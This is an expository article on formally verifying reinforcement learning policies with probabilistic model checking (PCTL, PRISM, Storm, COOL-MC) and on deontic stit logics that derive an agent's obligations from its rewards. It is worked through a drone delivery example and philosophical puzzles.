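# Model-checking whether a reinforcement learning policy meets its strategic obligations

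## Policies, environments and probability formulas

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions. The software, called an agent, tries actions in an environment, collects numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. Model checking is an older discipline that grew out of the study of computer programs. It uses an algorithm to determine whether a mathematical model of a system meets a requirement written in logical notation. Researchers who combine the two want to know what a trained policy guarantees before anyone relies on it. Some also ask what it ought to guarantee, and they describe this in terms of the agent's strategic obligations, which are roughly the outcomes that every reward-maximising policy brings about if the agent follows it throughout.

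*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes a drone that carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. The drone gains 10 points for reaching the hospital and loses 1 for each other cell of the map it visits, so training pushes it towards the shortest route. The designers also want it to avoid a children's playground, where a spill would be especially bad, with probability at least 0.75. The reward does not include this requirement, so they need a way to prove that a drone trained to deliver quickly also avoids the playground often enough.

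### The environment as a decision process

A proof needs a model of the city, and the usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP). As Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, defines it, an MDP has these parts:

- a finite set of states, one of them the initial state;
- a finite set of actions, some of which may be unavailable in some states;
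- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and available action;
- a reward function;
- labels, which mark each state with the basic facts that hold there, such as "goal" or "collision".

"Markov" means that the transition function's probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on anything earlier.

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's city, a move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The smaller example here keeps the conflict between speed and safety but has few enough states to work out by hand. The drone starts at a depot and can take one of two routes to the hospital. The short route takes one move, but with probability 0.3 the wind carries the drone over the playground, and it needs a second move to reach the hospital. The long route always takes two moves. The first ends over the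 river with probability 0.9 and over the playground with probability 0.1, and the hospital is one move from either place. The drone gains 10 for reaching the hospital and loses 1 for each move.

In PRISM, a modelling language that several model checkers accept, the environment without its rewards fits in a few lines:

```
mdp
module drone
  s : [0..3] init 0;  // 0 depot, 1 river, 2 playground, 3 hospital
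  [short] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=3) + 0.3:(s'=2);
  [long]  s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [on]    s=1 | s=2 -> 1.0:(s'=3);
  [stay]  s=3 -> 1.0:(s'=3);
endmodule
label "playground" = s=2;
label "hospital" = s=3;
```

The line for `short` means that this action is available in state 0 and leads to state 3 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3.

### Policies, their values and the chains they induce

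A deterministic policy names one action for each state. A stochastic policy chooses at random, with a set probability for each available action. Logicians and philosophers call a policy a "strategy". *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) also covers policies that take the whole past into account, but for simple questions, such as the best probability of reaching a target, a deterministic policy without memory does as well as any. A neural network usually acts as a deterministic policy without memory. It computes one number per action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. The two-route drone has a choice only at the depot, so it has two deterministic policies, one for each route.

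The value of a policy is the total reward one can expect from following it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the common discounted form, in which the value of a state s under a policy π is

Vπ(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

Here R is the reward for entering a state, E is the average over all possible runs, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. If every run ends after a limited number of steps, γ can be 1 and the rewards add up. The drone arrives after at most two moves, so we can use γ = 1. On the short route, it gains 10 for arriving, loses 1 for the first move and loses 1 more with probability 0.3, so its expected total reward is 10 − 1 − 0.3 = 8.7. On the long route, it always loses 1 for each of two moves, so its total is 10 − 2 = 8.0.

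An optimal policy is one with the highest value, which for this drone is the short route. A learned policy is the one that training produces. It may not be optimal, because training searches for high reward but can stop before finding the best policy.

Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, called the induced chain, because the policy determines the action in each state and the transition function gives the probabilities of the next states. Under the short-route policy, the chain moves from the depot to the hospital with probability 0.7 and to the playground with probability 0.3, and from the playground it always moves to the hospital. If the policy is stochastic, the chain's probabilities combine the policy's action probabilities with the environment's transition probabilities, as *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) sets out. For example,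 if the drone tosses a fair coin at the depot to choose its route, it goes straight to the hospital with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, over the playground with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20, and over the river with probability 0.45.

For a real network, the chain has to be built by running the network. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross uses, starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this in each of them. It never builds states the policy cannot reach, which matters a lot when the full MDP is too large to write out.

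### How checking differs from testing

To check one policy, a probabilistic model checker takes an MDP, the policy and a formal requirement. It returns a verdict and, if asked, the probability it is based on. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes how Storm, one of the main checkers, works. Storm builds the model from a description like the one above, simplifies it, and solves a system of equations for the probability. On request, it also returns diagnostic information, such as a policy that attains the best possible probability. When the requirement concerns only probabilities, the checker does not need the rewards used in training.

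Probabilistic model checking began in the 1980s as a way to show that randomised algorithms were correct, and has since been applied to network protocols, airbags, pacemakers and robots (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). Robotics engineers increasingly use it to generate policies as well as to check them.

A model checker computes the probability on the whole induced chain, without sampling. The alternative is to fly the drone many times, in a simulator or in the air, and count how often it avoids the playground. Suppose a drone that always takes the short route avoids the playground with probability 0.7, which is too low. In about one in six batches of 100 test flights, it will still avoid the playground 75 times or more and appear to pass. A larger batch makes that mistake less likely, but a failure that occurs once in ten thousand flights will usually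 not show up in a thousand.

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a reason particular to reinforcement learning. A policy's actions determine which situations it meets next, so small errors can compound, and a policy that looks sound at every step may still end in an unsafe state many steps later. Verification should therefore cover the policy together with its environment. In one of Gross's runs, a large language model wrote the weights of a policy network directly, without training, and then edited them to match a list of optimal actions. The edits brought the agreement to 98.4%, which would have looked reassuring in an ordinary test, but they also broke the safety requirement. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the policy met the requirement again.

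Checkers typically solve their equations by successive approximation, so the computed probability carries a numerical error. Storm's default precision is one in a million, but when Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1 on a model of a board game, Storm returned a winning probability of 0.58 instead of the correct 0.63. A more serious limitation is that the proof applies only to the model. If the real wind is stronger than the model's, a drone with a computed probability of 0.9 may do much worse over the real playground.

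### Reading the formulas

The requirements are usually written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which researchers proposed first for Markov chains and then for MDPs. PCTL has two kinds of formula. A path formula describes a single run, which is an infinite sequence of states. A state formula is true or false in a particular state. The characteristic state formula, P≥p[ψ], is true in a state if the runs from that state that satisfy the path formula ψ have a total probability of at least p. The formula P≤p[ψ] sets an upper bound instead.

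Makarova and Abbas build path formulas from "next" (X) and "until" (U), and derive the rest. "Eventually φ", written F φ, means that φ holds at some point of the run, and it abbreviates "true until φ". "Always φ", written G φ, means that φ never fails. A number attached to an operator sets a deadline in steps. For the two routes the readings and probabilities are these:

| Path formula | Read aloud | Short route | Long route |
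|---|---|---|---|
| F playground | the drone flies over the playground at some point | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| G ¬playground | the drone never flies over the playground | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| F hospital | the drone reaches the hospital sooner or later | 1 | 1 |
| F≤1 hospital | the drone reaches the hospital within one move | 0.7 | 0 |
| ¬playground U hospital | the drone reaches the hospital, and stays clear of the playground until then | 0.7 | 0.9 |

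The second and last rows agree here only because this drone always reaches the hospital. A drone that never left the depot would satisfy "never over the playground" with probability 1 and "clear of the playground until the hospital" with probability 0, so designers have to decide which of the two they mean.

State formulas can also appear inside path formulas. For example, P≥1[G (playground → P≥1[X hospital])] means that it is certain that whenever the drone is over the playground, it is certain to be at the hospital one move later. This formula is true on both routes.

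The drone's requirement is P≥0.75[G ¬playground]. This is equivalent to P≤0.25[F playground], since a run either crosses the playground at some point or never does. The short-route policy avoids the playground with probability 0.7, which violates the requirement, and the long-route policy avoids it with probability 0.9, which satisfies the requirement. Requiring certainty would be pointless, because the wind can push the drone over the playground on either route. The threshold of 0.75 has to come from outside the logic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas would base it on a risk analysis and on how much risk the people concerned will accept, and Makarova and Abbas point to the failure rates of a system's components.

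### Why a probability needs a policy

As Makarova and Abbas point out, the probability of a path formula is undefined in an MDP, because it depends on actions that nobody has chosen yet. The MDP does determine a maximum and a minimum probability over all policies, written Pmax and Pmin. In the two-route city, the formula G ¬playground, which says that the drone always avoids the playground, has a maximum of 0.9 and a minimum of 0.7. The coin-tossing drone satisfies it with probability 0.8. The maximum is useful to know before setting a threshold, because no policy can meet a threshold above it. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's larger city, the maximum is 0.998.

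Without a fixed policy, a formula such as P≥0.75[G ¬playground] needs a convention for when an MDP satisfies it. Under the standard convention, which Kwiatkowska and colleagues give in their 2021 overview, an MDP satisfies the formula if every policy does. They call checking this verification, and they call the search for at least one satisfying policy synthesis. The two-route MDP fails verification because a policy can take the short route, but synthesis succeeds with the long route. Neither result shows whether the trained drone is safe. To determine that, the checker has to work on the chain that the drone's own policy induces.

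A policy that is best for one objective can perform well below the best for another. Volk and colleagues show this on First Orchard, a children's game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Their only choice is which fruit to take when the die shows a basket. Storm found a policy with the highest possible chance of winning, 0.63. In the chain that this policy induces, the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.77. The highest probability that any policy can achieve for the cherries alone is 0.91.

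Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, makes the same comparison for a learned policy. A neural network decided each year which of three road bridges to maintain or replace out of a shared budget. Its probability of a safety violation over twenty years was 3.5%, using deterioration rates that Gross made up, while the minimum over all policies was 0%. The gap alone shows only that a safer policy exists. Gross reads it as a sign that the learned policy is suboptimal, which may well be true. But the reward also counted the cost of repairs, and a policy that is optimal for such a reward might accept some risk to save money, much as the optimal drone accepts the playground to save a move.

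### What the drone does and what it ought to do

Checking the short-route policy shows that the drone avoids the playground with probability 0.7, so the formula is false. PCTL cannot express whether the drone ought to avoid it more often. In PCTL one can assert φ or ¬φ, where φ is the requirement, and these contradict each other. After a failed check, a designer wants to say both that the drone ought to make φ true and that it does not, which are compatible claims. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas raise this objection against traditional specification languages generally, and turn to deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

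Engineers often work without a deontic logic. They write a formula, call it a requirement and treat a failed check as a fault, without formalizing the "ought". This works until someone needs to reason about the obligation itself, for example about what the drone should do once it has drifted over the playground, or about whether its reward and its requirement favor the same behavior. For the two-route drone they conflict, since the route that fails the requirement is worth 8.7 and the route that meets it is worth 8.0. This is awkward for Expected Act Utilitarianism, the deontic logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas adopt, because it derives an agent's obligations from its rewards. Under this logic, an agent ought to ensure whatever its actions of highest expected value guarantee.

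## Obligation as what every best action guarantees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists many notions that deontic logic deals with, including obligation, permission, blame, responsibility and "better than". Most systems start from an operator for "it is obligatory that" and use it to define prohibition and permission. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, and permissible if it is not forbidden.

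In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) explain that the necessity operator of temporal logics cannot represent obligation, because whatever is necessary is also true, and agents sometimes fail to do what they ought to. They distinguish four statements about a car: it will change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, it can change lanes, and it ought to change lanes. The first may be true only because the road is slippery. Stit logic can express all four.

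### Moments, histories and actions

"Stit" is short for "sees to it that". Stit logics represent time as a tree. Moments are the points where the tree can branch, and a history is one complete path through it, or one way everything might go. At each moment the agent chooses among actions, where an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. Chance or other agents determine which history in that set comes about. If two histories diverge only at a later moment, no action available now can include one and exclude the other. When several agents choose at once, every combination of their choices must be possible.

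In this framework, an agent sees to it that A when A holds in every history of the action it takes. This is written [α cstit: A], where α is the agent and the "c" honours Brian Chellas, who introduced a similar operator. Under this definition, an agent sees to it that two and two make four whatever it does. A stricter "deliberative" operator, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also use in the 2020 paper, adds the condition that A fails in at least one history through that moment.

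### Horty's ranking by dominance

To work out what an agent ought to do, we also need a way to tell which actions are best, so each history gets a number, its value. The philosopher John Horty compares actions instead of histories, to avoid a problem with the simplest rule, which is that an agent ought to do whatever it does in the best histories. Suppose a second player lays down a coin, heads or tails, at the moment when the agent decides whether to bet on it. A correct guess wins €10, a wrong guess wins nothing, and an agent that doesn't bet gets €5. The agent bets and wins in the best histories, so under the simple rule it ought to bet. That is hard to believe when the agent has no idea how the coin will lie. The review of Horty's 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this the gambling objection.

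Horty borrowed the comparison from the decision-theoretic study of choice under uncertainty, as the abstract of the earlier paper *Agency and obligation* explains. It compares two actions while holding fixed what all the other agents do at the same moment. An action K′ is at least as good as K if, whatever the others do, every history of K′ is worth at least as much as every history of K. K′ strictly dominates K if, in addition, K is not at least as good as K′. An action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it. When the agent has finitely many actions, it ought to see to it that A exactly when every optimal action guarantees A. In the coin game, betting on heads is better than staying out if the coin shows heads and worse if it shows tails. No action dominates another, so all three are optimal, and the agent has no obligation to bet.

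Dominance is enough to decide between the drone's two routes. A run on the short route is worth 9 or 8, depending on the wind, and every run on the long route is worth 8, so the drone ought to take the short route whatever the probabilities are. Dominance does not settle most decisions under chance, because it ranks neither of two actions above the other when the worst outcome of each is worse than the best outcome of the other.

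### Ranking by expected value

In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas keep Horty's idea that an agent ought to ensure what all its best actions guarantee, but rank the actions by expected value. This ranking makes Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU) suitable for reinforcement learning. The formulas inside the obligation operator come from PCTL, so an obligation can concern the probability of an event.

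They call the worth of an action K its quality, Q(K). If no later choice makes a difference to the value, it is the average value of the histories in K:

Q(K) = Σ Value(h) · Pr(h | m), summed over the histories h in K.

Otherwise one works backwards from the later moments:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′), summed over the moments m′ that K can lead to next.

The maximum is over the actions K′ available at m′. An action's quality is therefore what the agent can expect if it takes that action and then chooses as well as possible. The set of optimal actions at m, written E-Optimal, contains the actions with the highest quality at m. The expected ought, written ⊗[α cstit: A], is true at m when every action in E-Optimal guarantees A.

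The published illustration is a tree with two moments and five histories:

```
m --K1-- m' --K3------------- h1   A      value 7
            \-K4--+-- 0.7 --- h2   B, H   value 8
                  \-- 0.3 --- h3   B, T   value 4

m --K2--+-- 0.5 ------------- h4   B, H   value 10
        \-- 0.5 ------------- h5   B, T   value 5
```

A can be read as "abstains", B as "bets", and H and T as heads and tails. The agent can bet on a fair coin straight away (K2), or wait (K1) and then choose between a sure 7 (K3) and a bet on a biased coin (K4). At the later moment m′, Q(K3) = 7.0 and Q(K4) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. Waiting leads to m′ for certain, so Q(K1) is the value of the better option there, 7.0. The immediate bet is worth Q(K2) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. K2 is the only optimal action at m, and B holds in both of its histories, so the agent ought to see to it that B.

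The agent has no obligation to see to it that H, because K2 does not guarantee heads. It is obligated to ensure P≥0.5[H], since heads follows K2 with probability 0.5. The logic needs PCTL inside it because few actions in an uncertain world guarantee an outcome, though every action guarantees something about the probabilities.

Obligations also change with the moment. If the agent wrongly waits, it arrives at m′, where the sure 7 is best, so it now ought to ensure A and no longer ought to ensure B. At m, K1 guarantees neither A nor B, because the agent might still choose either K3 or K4 later. The ought defined here is a momentary obligation, which counts good future choices when computing an action's value but not when determining what the action guarantees. This difference matters once K1 is the better action.

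Horty's ordering does not use probabilities, and it yields no definite obligation on the same tree. K1 contains histories worth 7, 8 and 4, and K2 contains histories worth 10 and 5, so neither dominates. Both are therefore optimal, and together they guarantee only "A or B", which is true whatever the agent does.

When several actions tie for best, the agent ought to ensure only what all of them guarantee. If the drone's moves carried no penalty, both routes would be worth 10. The drone would still be obliged to reach the hospital and to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.7, but not to choose a particular route. Under this logic, an agent never has obligations to ensure both A and not-A, and it can always ensure what it ought to. This is convenient for a model checker, but it means that a moral dilemma, in which every option breaks some duty, cannot arise, because competing considerations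 have already been combined into one number.

### From a decision process to a tree

Evaluating a stit formula requires a tree, but the states of an MDP can lead back to one another, so one first unrolls the MDP into a tree. The initial state becomes the root moment, and each state that an action can lead to becomes a later moment. Each action available in a state becomes a stit action at the corresponding moment, and the transition probabilities stay the same. A state that the agent visits three times in one run becomes three moments, as Makarova and Abbas show on an MDP with four states. A history is one complete run, and its value is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

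The root of the drone's tree is the depot, and each route has its own branch to the playground, so the playground appears at two moments even though it is one state. The tree has four histories, worth 9 and 8 on the short route and 8 and 8 on the long one. The recursion gives Q(short) = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7 and Q(long) = 8.0, which equal the values of the two policies.

The agreement is general. Reinforcement learning has its own recursion for the quality of an action a in a state s, named after Richard Bellman:

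Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · ( R(s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ).

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and R and γ are the reward and the discount factor, as before. An action is Bellman-optimal if no other action in that state has a higher Q. The tree recursion has neither R nor γ in it, because the value of a history already contains the rewards. To see that the two rank actions alike, take a moment m that is n steps from the root and corresponds to the state s. All histories through m share the rewards collected so far, which add up to some constant c, and the discount has shrunk all later rewards by the same factor. So

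Q(K) = c + γⁿ⁺¹ · Q(s, a),

where K is the stit action that corresponds to a. Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number do not change which action comes first. The optimal actions in the tree are exactly the Bellman-optimal ones, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved in 2022, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can find them without building the tree, which for most MDPs is infinite.

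### From reward to obligation

With the translation in place, there is an argument that leads from a table of rewards to a claim about what a machine ought to do:

1. The total reward along a history measures how good that history is.
2. When outcomes are uncertain, the better action is the one with the higher expected value, provided the agent chooses as well as possible afterwards.
3. An agent ought to ensure exactly what all its best actions guarantee.
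4. In an MDP, the best actions are the Bellman-optimal ones.

Therefore a reinforcement learning agent ought to ensure exactly what every Bellman-optimal action guarantees.

The moral assumptions are in the first two premises. The third is Horty's definition, which has some odd results because it implies that an agent ought to ensure every logical consequence of what it ought to ensure. The fourth is a theorem.

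The second premise is a problem because a high average can outweigh a rare catastrophe. Suppose that one in a thousand crossings of the playground ends with a spill, and that the designers include this in the reward. A spill subtracts C points and changes nothing else. The short route crosses the playground with probability 0.3 and the long route with probability 0.1, so a spill happens on 3 in 10,000 short deliveries and 1 in 10,000 long ones. The short route was ahead by 0.7, and its lead is now 0.7 − 0.0002 × C, which disappears only when C reaches 3,500. Even with a penalty of 1,000, a hundred times the reward for a delivery, the drone still ought to take the short route.

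Someone who accepts expected value will reply that the designers should have set the penalty above 1,000 if a spill over a playground is worse than that. This works for any one finite model, because some penalty is always large enough. But the penalty needed depends on the probabilities as well as on how bad a spill is. If only one crossing in a million ended in a spill, the penalty would have to exceed 3.5 million to make the drone take the safer route. A person who thinks that no amount of time saved justifies any added risk to the children has no particular number in mind, and can only keep raising the penalty until the drone takes that route. Horty's dominance ordering does not help either, because once spills are possible, neither route dominates and the drone has no obligation to take the safer one. A rule that compares only worst cases also fails, because the worst case on both routes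 is a spill.

The first premise fails more often, simply because designers write rewards to get a job done. Makarova and Abbas describe a home care robot whose reward favours finishing three tasks quickly: reminding a person to take their medication, helping them in and out of the shower, and making breakfast. The quickest order may well put the medication before breakfast, although it should come after breakfast on every day except a fasting day. If so, the argument above implies that the robot ought to do the tasks in the wrong order. Similarly, the original drone's reward does not mention the playground, so the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground with probability 0.75. It even has an unwanted obligation to ensure that it flies over the playground with probability at least 0.3, since its only optimal action, the short route, guarantees that.

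In the 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas respond that EAU is not committed to a particular ethical framework, and that "utilitarian" in its name refers only to the way it evaluates histories. They claim that choosing a reward implicitly embeds ethical and social values, and that the logic makes these values explicit. Saying that the drone "ought" to cross the playground three times in ten then means only that its reward favours doing so, which a worried designer needs to know. They give the example of an autonomous car that is permitted to put others at risk to protect its passengers, which other drivers would want to know whether or not they approve.

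Four graduate students helped test this use of the logic on a small grid MDP with a cliff to avoid and a goal to reach. Listing every obligation is impractical because there can be more than 100,000 short formulas, and most of the true ones are trivial. One, for example, concerned the probability of waiting in a cell that the agent can never enter. So a search program proposed obligations, the students rated how interesting they were on a scale from 0 to 100, and the program learned from the ratings. Its final proposals scored 66 on average, against 13 for true obligations picked at random. This suggests that a person can learn something about a reward from the obligations it generates, but four people and a toy grid are slight evidence, and an interesting obligation does not necessarily give ethical insight.

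If EAU is read as descriptive, a badly chosen reward does not refute it, because the bad obligation correctly describes that reward. But an obligation derived this way gives no reason to approve of the behaviour. The defence is weaker for the second premise than for the first. One can assign values to histories according to almost any ethical view, but the logic will always average them, and willingness to trade a small risk of disaster for a steady gain is itself a moral position.

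Makarova and Abbas address the problem differently, using two rewards. The explicit reward encodes the agent's mission. The implicit reward, which nobody writes down, is whatever reward would make the norm's content optimal. A drone can then have a mission of fast delivery and a duty of care that conflicts with it, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by a duty. But the duty no longer follows from the reward on which the agent trained, so a person has to supply it as a formula.

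### Obligations that depend on what the agent believes

EAU takes its probabilities from the MDP, and an agent in an MDP always knows which state it is in. Other stit logics drop these assumptions. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) discusses three puzzles of Horty's in which the agent bets on a coin that has already landed but is hidden. The first puzzle uses the payoffs given above. Because the coin has landed, one of the two bets is the best action. The agent knows this, though not which bet it is, so it knows that it ought to gamble. In the second puzzle, staying out also pays €10, yet the agent does not know that it ought to stay out. In the third, staying out pays nothing, and the agent knows that it ought to win but cannot knowingly do so.

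They solve this by separating two oughts. The objective ought is Horty's. The subjective ought compares actions across all the moments the agent cannot tell apart, and ranks one action above another only if it does at least as well in each of them. The agent then has no subjective obligation to gamble in the first game, and ought to stay out in the second. In the third it ought to bet, but has no obligation to win. Expected value gives the same three results if the agent thinks heads and tails equally likely, since a bet is worth €5 in every game, while staying out is worth €5 in the first, €10 in the second and nothing in the third.

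The two methods give different results when the agent considers some situations more likely than others. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds a third ought, based on expected value under the agent's own probabilities. Its example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient eats a full meal an hour before admission to hospital for urgent surgery, the chart wrongly shows an empty stomach, and the doctor gives an anaesthetic that kills the patient. The paper assigns value 1 to a safely anaesthetised patient, 0 to a patient without anaesthetic and −1 to a death. Objectively, the doctor ought to have withheld the drug. The subjective ought requires neither giving nor withholding the drug, because giving it is better in one of the two possible situations and worse in the other. But if the doctor thinks it more likely than not that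 the patient has fasted, giving the drug has the higher expected value and is right by the belief-based ought. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use the difference between the objective and belief-based oughts to explain why the doctor caused the death but still deserves to be excused.

Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives a similar ought outside stit logic. The test case is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, nobody knows which, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one drowns them all, and blocking neither drowns one. If the two locations are equally likely, blocking a shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. One therefore ought to block neither, even though another action would certainly have been better. In this logic, obligations apply directly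 to actions and can be conditional, and the logic tracks how an action changes what the agent knows. It currently treats all the situations an agent considers possible as equally likely.

For an agent in an MDP, EAU falls between the objective and the belief-based versions. It averages over chance, as the doctor does, but it uses the probabilities in the model, which neither the real frequencies nor anything the agent has learned can correct. If the modeller had entered the chart's error as a transition probability, the injection would have counted as right under the logic, with no sign of the error.

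### Obligations without values

*The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) replaces the numerical values of Horty's utilitarian stit semantics with a relation that marks, for each agent, which possible worlds are ideal. It ought to be the case for the agent that A if A holds in all of them. The paper distinguishes ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can", and Horty's semantics builds in one of them, namely that some available choice guarantees what the agent ought to bring about. Removing the values lets van Berkel and Lyon add or remove such principles one at a time.

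Under one of their additions, something is an obligation only if its opposite is possible. This removes trivial obligations, such as the one about the unreachable cell, and would have saved the four students some work. A stronger variant requires that the agent itself could ensure the opposite.

If one marks as ideal every history that belongs to an optimal action, the ought over ideal worlds coincides with the ought over optimal actions, at least for formulas without probabilities. But the connection with reward is lost. Someone has to mark the ideal worlds, and such a mark cannot express that crossing the playground with probability 0.1 is better than crossing it with probability 0.3. That loss may be acceptable to someone who wants to write down norms directly, but someone who starts from a trained agent and its reward has only the values as evidence of what the designers wanted.

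## Obligations over a whole course of action

A trained policy determines what the agent does in every state it can reach. But a momentary obligation covers only what the next action guarantees, which is usually very little when the agent still has many choices to make.

A change to the two-route drone example shows the problem. Suppose the designers fine the drone 5 points for flying over the playground. The short route is then worth 8.7 − 0.3 × 5 = 7.2 and the long route 8.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 7.5, so the long route is optimal, and a drone that takes it avoids the playground with probability 0.9. Suppose the model also lets the drone fly from the river over the playground before going on to the hospital. The detour adds a move and incurs a fine, so no optimal policy includes it. But a drone that sets out on the long route and then takes the detour is certain to cross the playground. Setting out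 on the long route therefore no longer guarantees avoiding the playground with probability 0.75, or any probability above zero, and the drone loses its momentary obligation even though no optimal policy uses the detour.

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's larger city example, the drone picks a direction in every cell, so it nearly always still has a bad option. They regard this as a shortcoming of their original logic, since an agent normally keeps following its optimal policy. Their 2024 paper adds obligations that depend on the whole policy.

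### Horty's strategies

The idea comes from "Strategic Oughts", a chapter of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). A strategy maps moments to actions available at them, so unlike a memoryless policy, it can choose differently on two visits to the same state. Each strategy leaves open a set of histories. Horty ranks strategies by dominance, much as he ranks single actions, and an agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal strategy guarantees A.

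Horty also uses a "field" to limit how far ahead the agent plans. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, describe it as a part of the tree within which the agent compares strategies. If the field contains only the present moment, the strategic ought reduces to the momentary one. McNamara, in the review *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*, calls Horty's chapter on the strategic ought a thumbnail sketch, and Horty conceded that a proper treatment might need a richer formalism.

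McNamara also raises an objection to dominance that becomes more serious as plans get longer. Suppose I have promised to be somewhere and can only get there by car. At every junction another driver might run a red light and kill me, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and under dominance I have no obligation to keep the appointment. Each junction adds a history that ends badly. Ranking by expected value avoids this problem because an unlikely collision gets little weight.

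### The definitions for EAU

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's version, a policy π allows one or more of the available actions at each moment. The histories it leaves open from a moment m, written H(m, π), are those that stay within the allowed actions at every moment they pass through from m onwards. If |A| is the set of histories through m in which A holds, the definitions are:

- **Strategic stit.** [α s-stit: A] is true at m in a history h if there is a policy π such that h belongs to H(m, π) and H(m, π) ⊆ |A|.
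- **Expected strategic ought.** ⊗[α s-stit: A] is true at m if H(m, π) ⊆ |A| for every optimal policy π.

The first requires some policy to guarantee A, and the second requires every optimal policy to do so. A policy is optimal if it allows only actions of the highest quality Q(K) at every moment, including moments it never reaches, though these add no histories and so don't affect the obligation. These definitions have no field, since a policy covers everything from now on. When A is a probability formula and the policy allows one action per moment, the policy guarantees A if A is true in the chain the policy induces.

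The tree from the last section gives the same answer under both oughts as long as the sure option is worth 7, because betting at once is then best and leaves nothing more to choose. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore raise the value of h1 from 7 to 10:

```
m --K1-- m' --K3------------- h1   A      value 10
            \-K4--+-- 0.7 --- h2   B, H   value 8
                  \-- 0.3 --- h3   B, T   value 4

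m --K2--+-- 0.5 ------------- h4   B, H   value 10
        \-- 0.5 ------------- h5   B, T   value 5
```

At m′, K3 is now worth 10 and K4 is still worth 6.8. Waiting (K1) always leads to m′, so Q(K1) = 10, which is higher than Q(K2) = 7.5 for betting immediately. The only optimal policy is to wait at m (K1) and then abstain at m′ (K3). This policy leaves only h1 open, and A holds on h1, so the agent has a strategic obligation to ensure A.

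The agent has no momentary obligation to ensure A, because K1 on its own contains h1, h2 and h3, and the agent bets in the last two. The probabilities show the same difference. K1 guarantees only that the probability of heads is at most 0.7, which is its value if the agent later chooses K4, whereas the optimal policy guarantees that it is 0.

Every momentary obligation is also a strategic one, because every history of an optimal policy begins with an optimal action. The strategic ought can therefore add obligations but not remove them. In the drone's case, it restores the obligation that the detour removed, because the optimal policy sets out on the long route, flies straight on from the river, and avoids the playground with probability 0.9.

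A policy that allows too many actions may guarantee very little. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider one that allows K1 and K2 at m but only K3 at m′. By their definition, only histories h1, h4 and h5 are open under this policy, because h2 and h3 run through K4, which it rules out. They list all five histories as open, but their conclusion still holds, since none of A, B, H and T is true in all three that are actually open.

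### Being able to and being obliged to

Strategic stit without the ought is close to a statement of ability, for which computer scientists have a well-established logic called alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). ATL grew out of a logic for reasoning about the possible paths of a computation, and Ramírez Abarca (2023) explains in *From ATL to Stit Theory* that its creators introduced it to reason about strategies. Its characteristic formula means that an agent or group has a strategy that ensures an outcome whatever everyone else does. In *Embedding Alternating-time Temporal Logic in Strategic STIT Logic of Agency*, Broersen, Herzig and Troquard (2006) translated ATL into a slightly adapted version of Horty's framework and proved the translation correct.

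An ATL formula can express that a strategy is available, but not that the agent is carrying it out or ought to. In the changed tree, the agent has a strategy that ensures A (wait, then abstain) and one that ensures B (bet at once), but it is obliged to ensure only A. Shuffling the values of the five histories might change the agent's obligations but would not change its abilities.

The formal definition of strategic stit requires a policy that both guarantees A and leaves the history h open. In h4 the agent bets at once, so [α s-stit: A] is false there, even though a policy that guarantees A was available at m. To say only that the agent is able to guarantee A, one says that the formula is true in at least one history through m.

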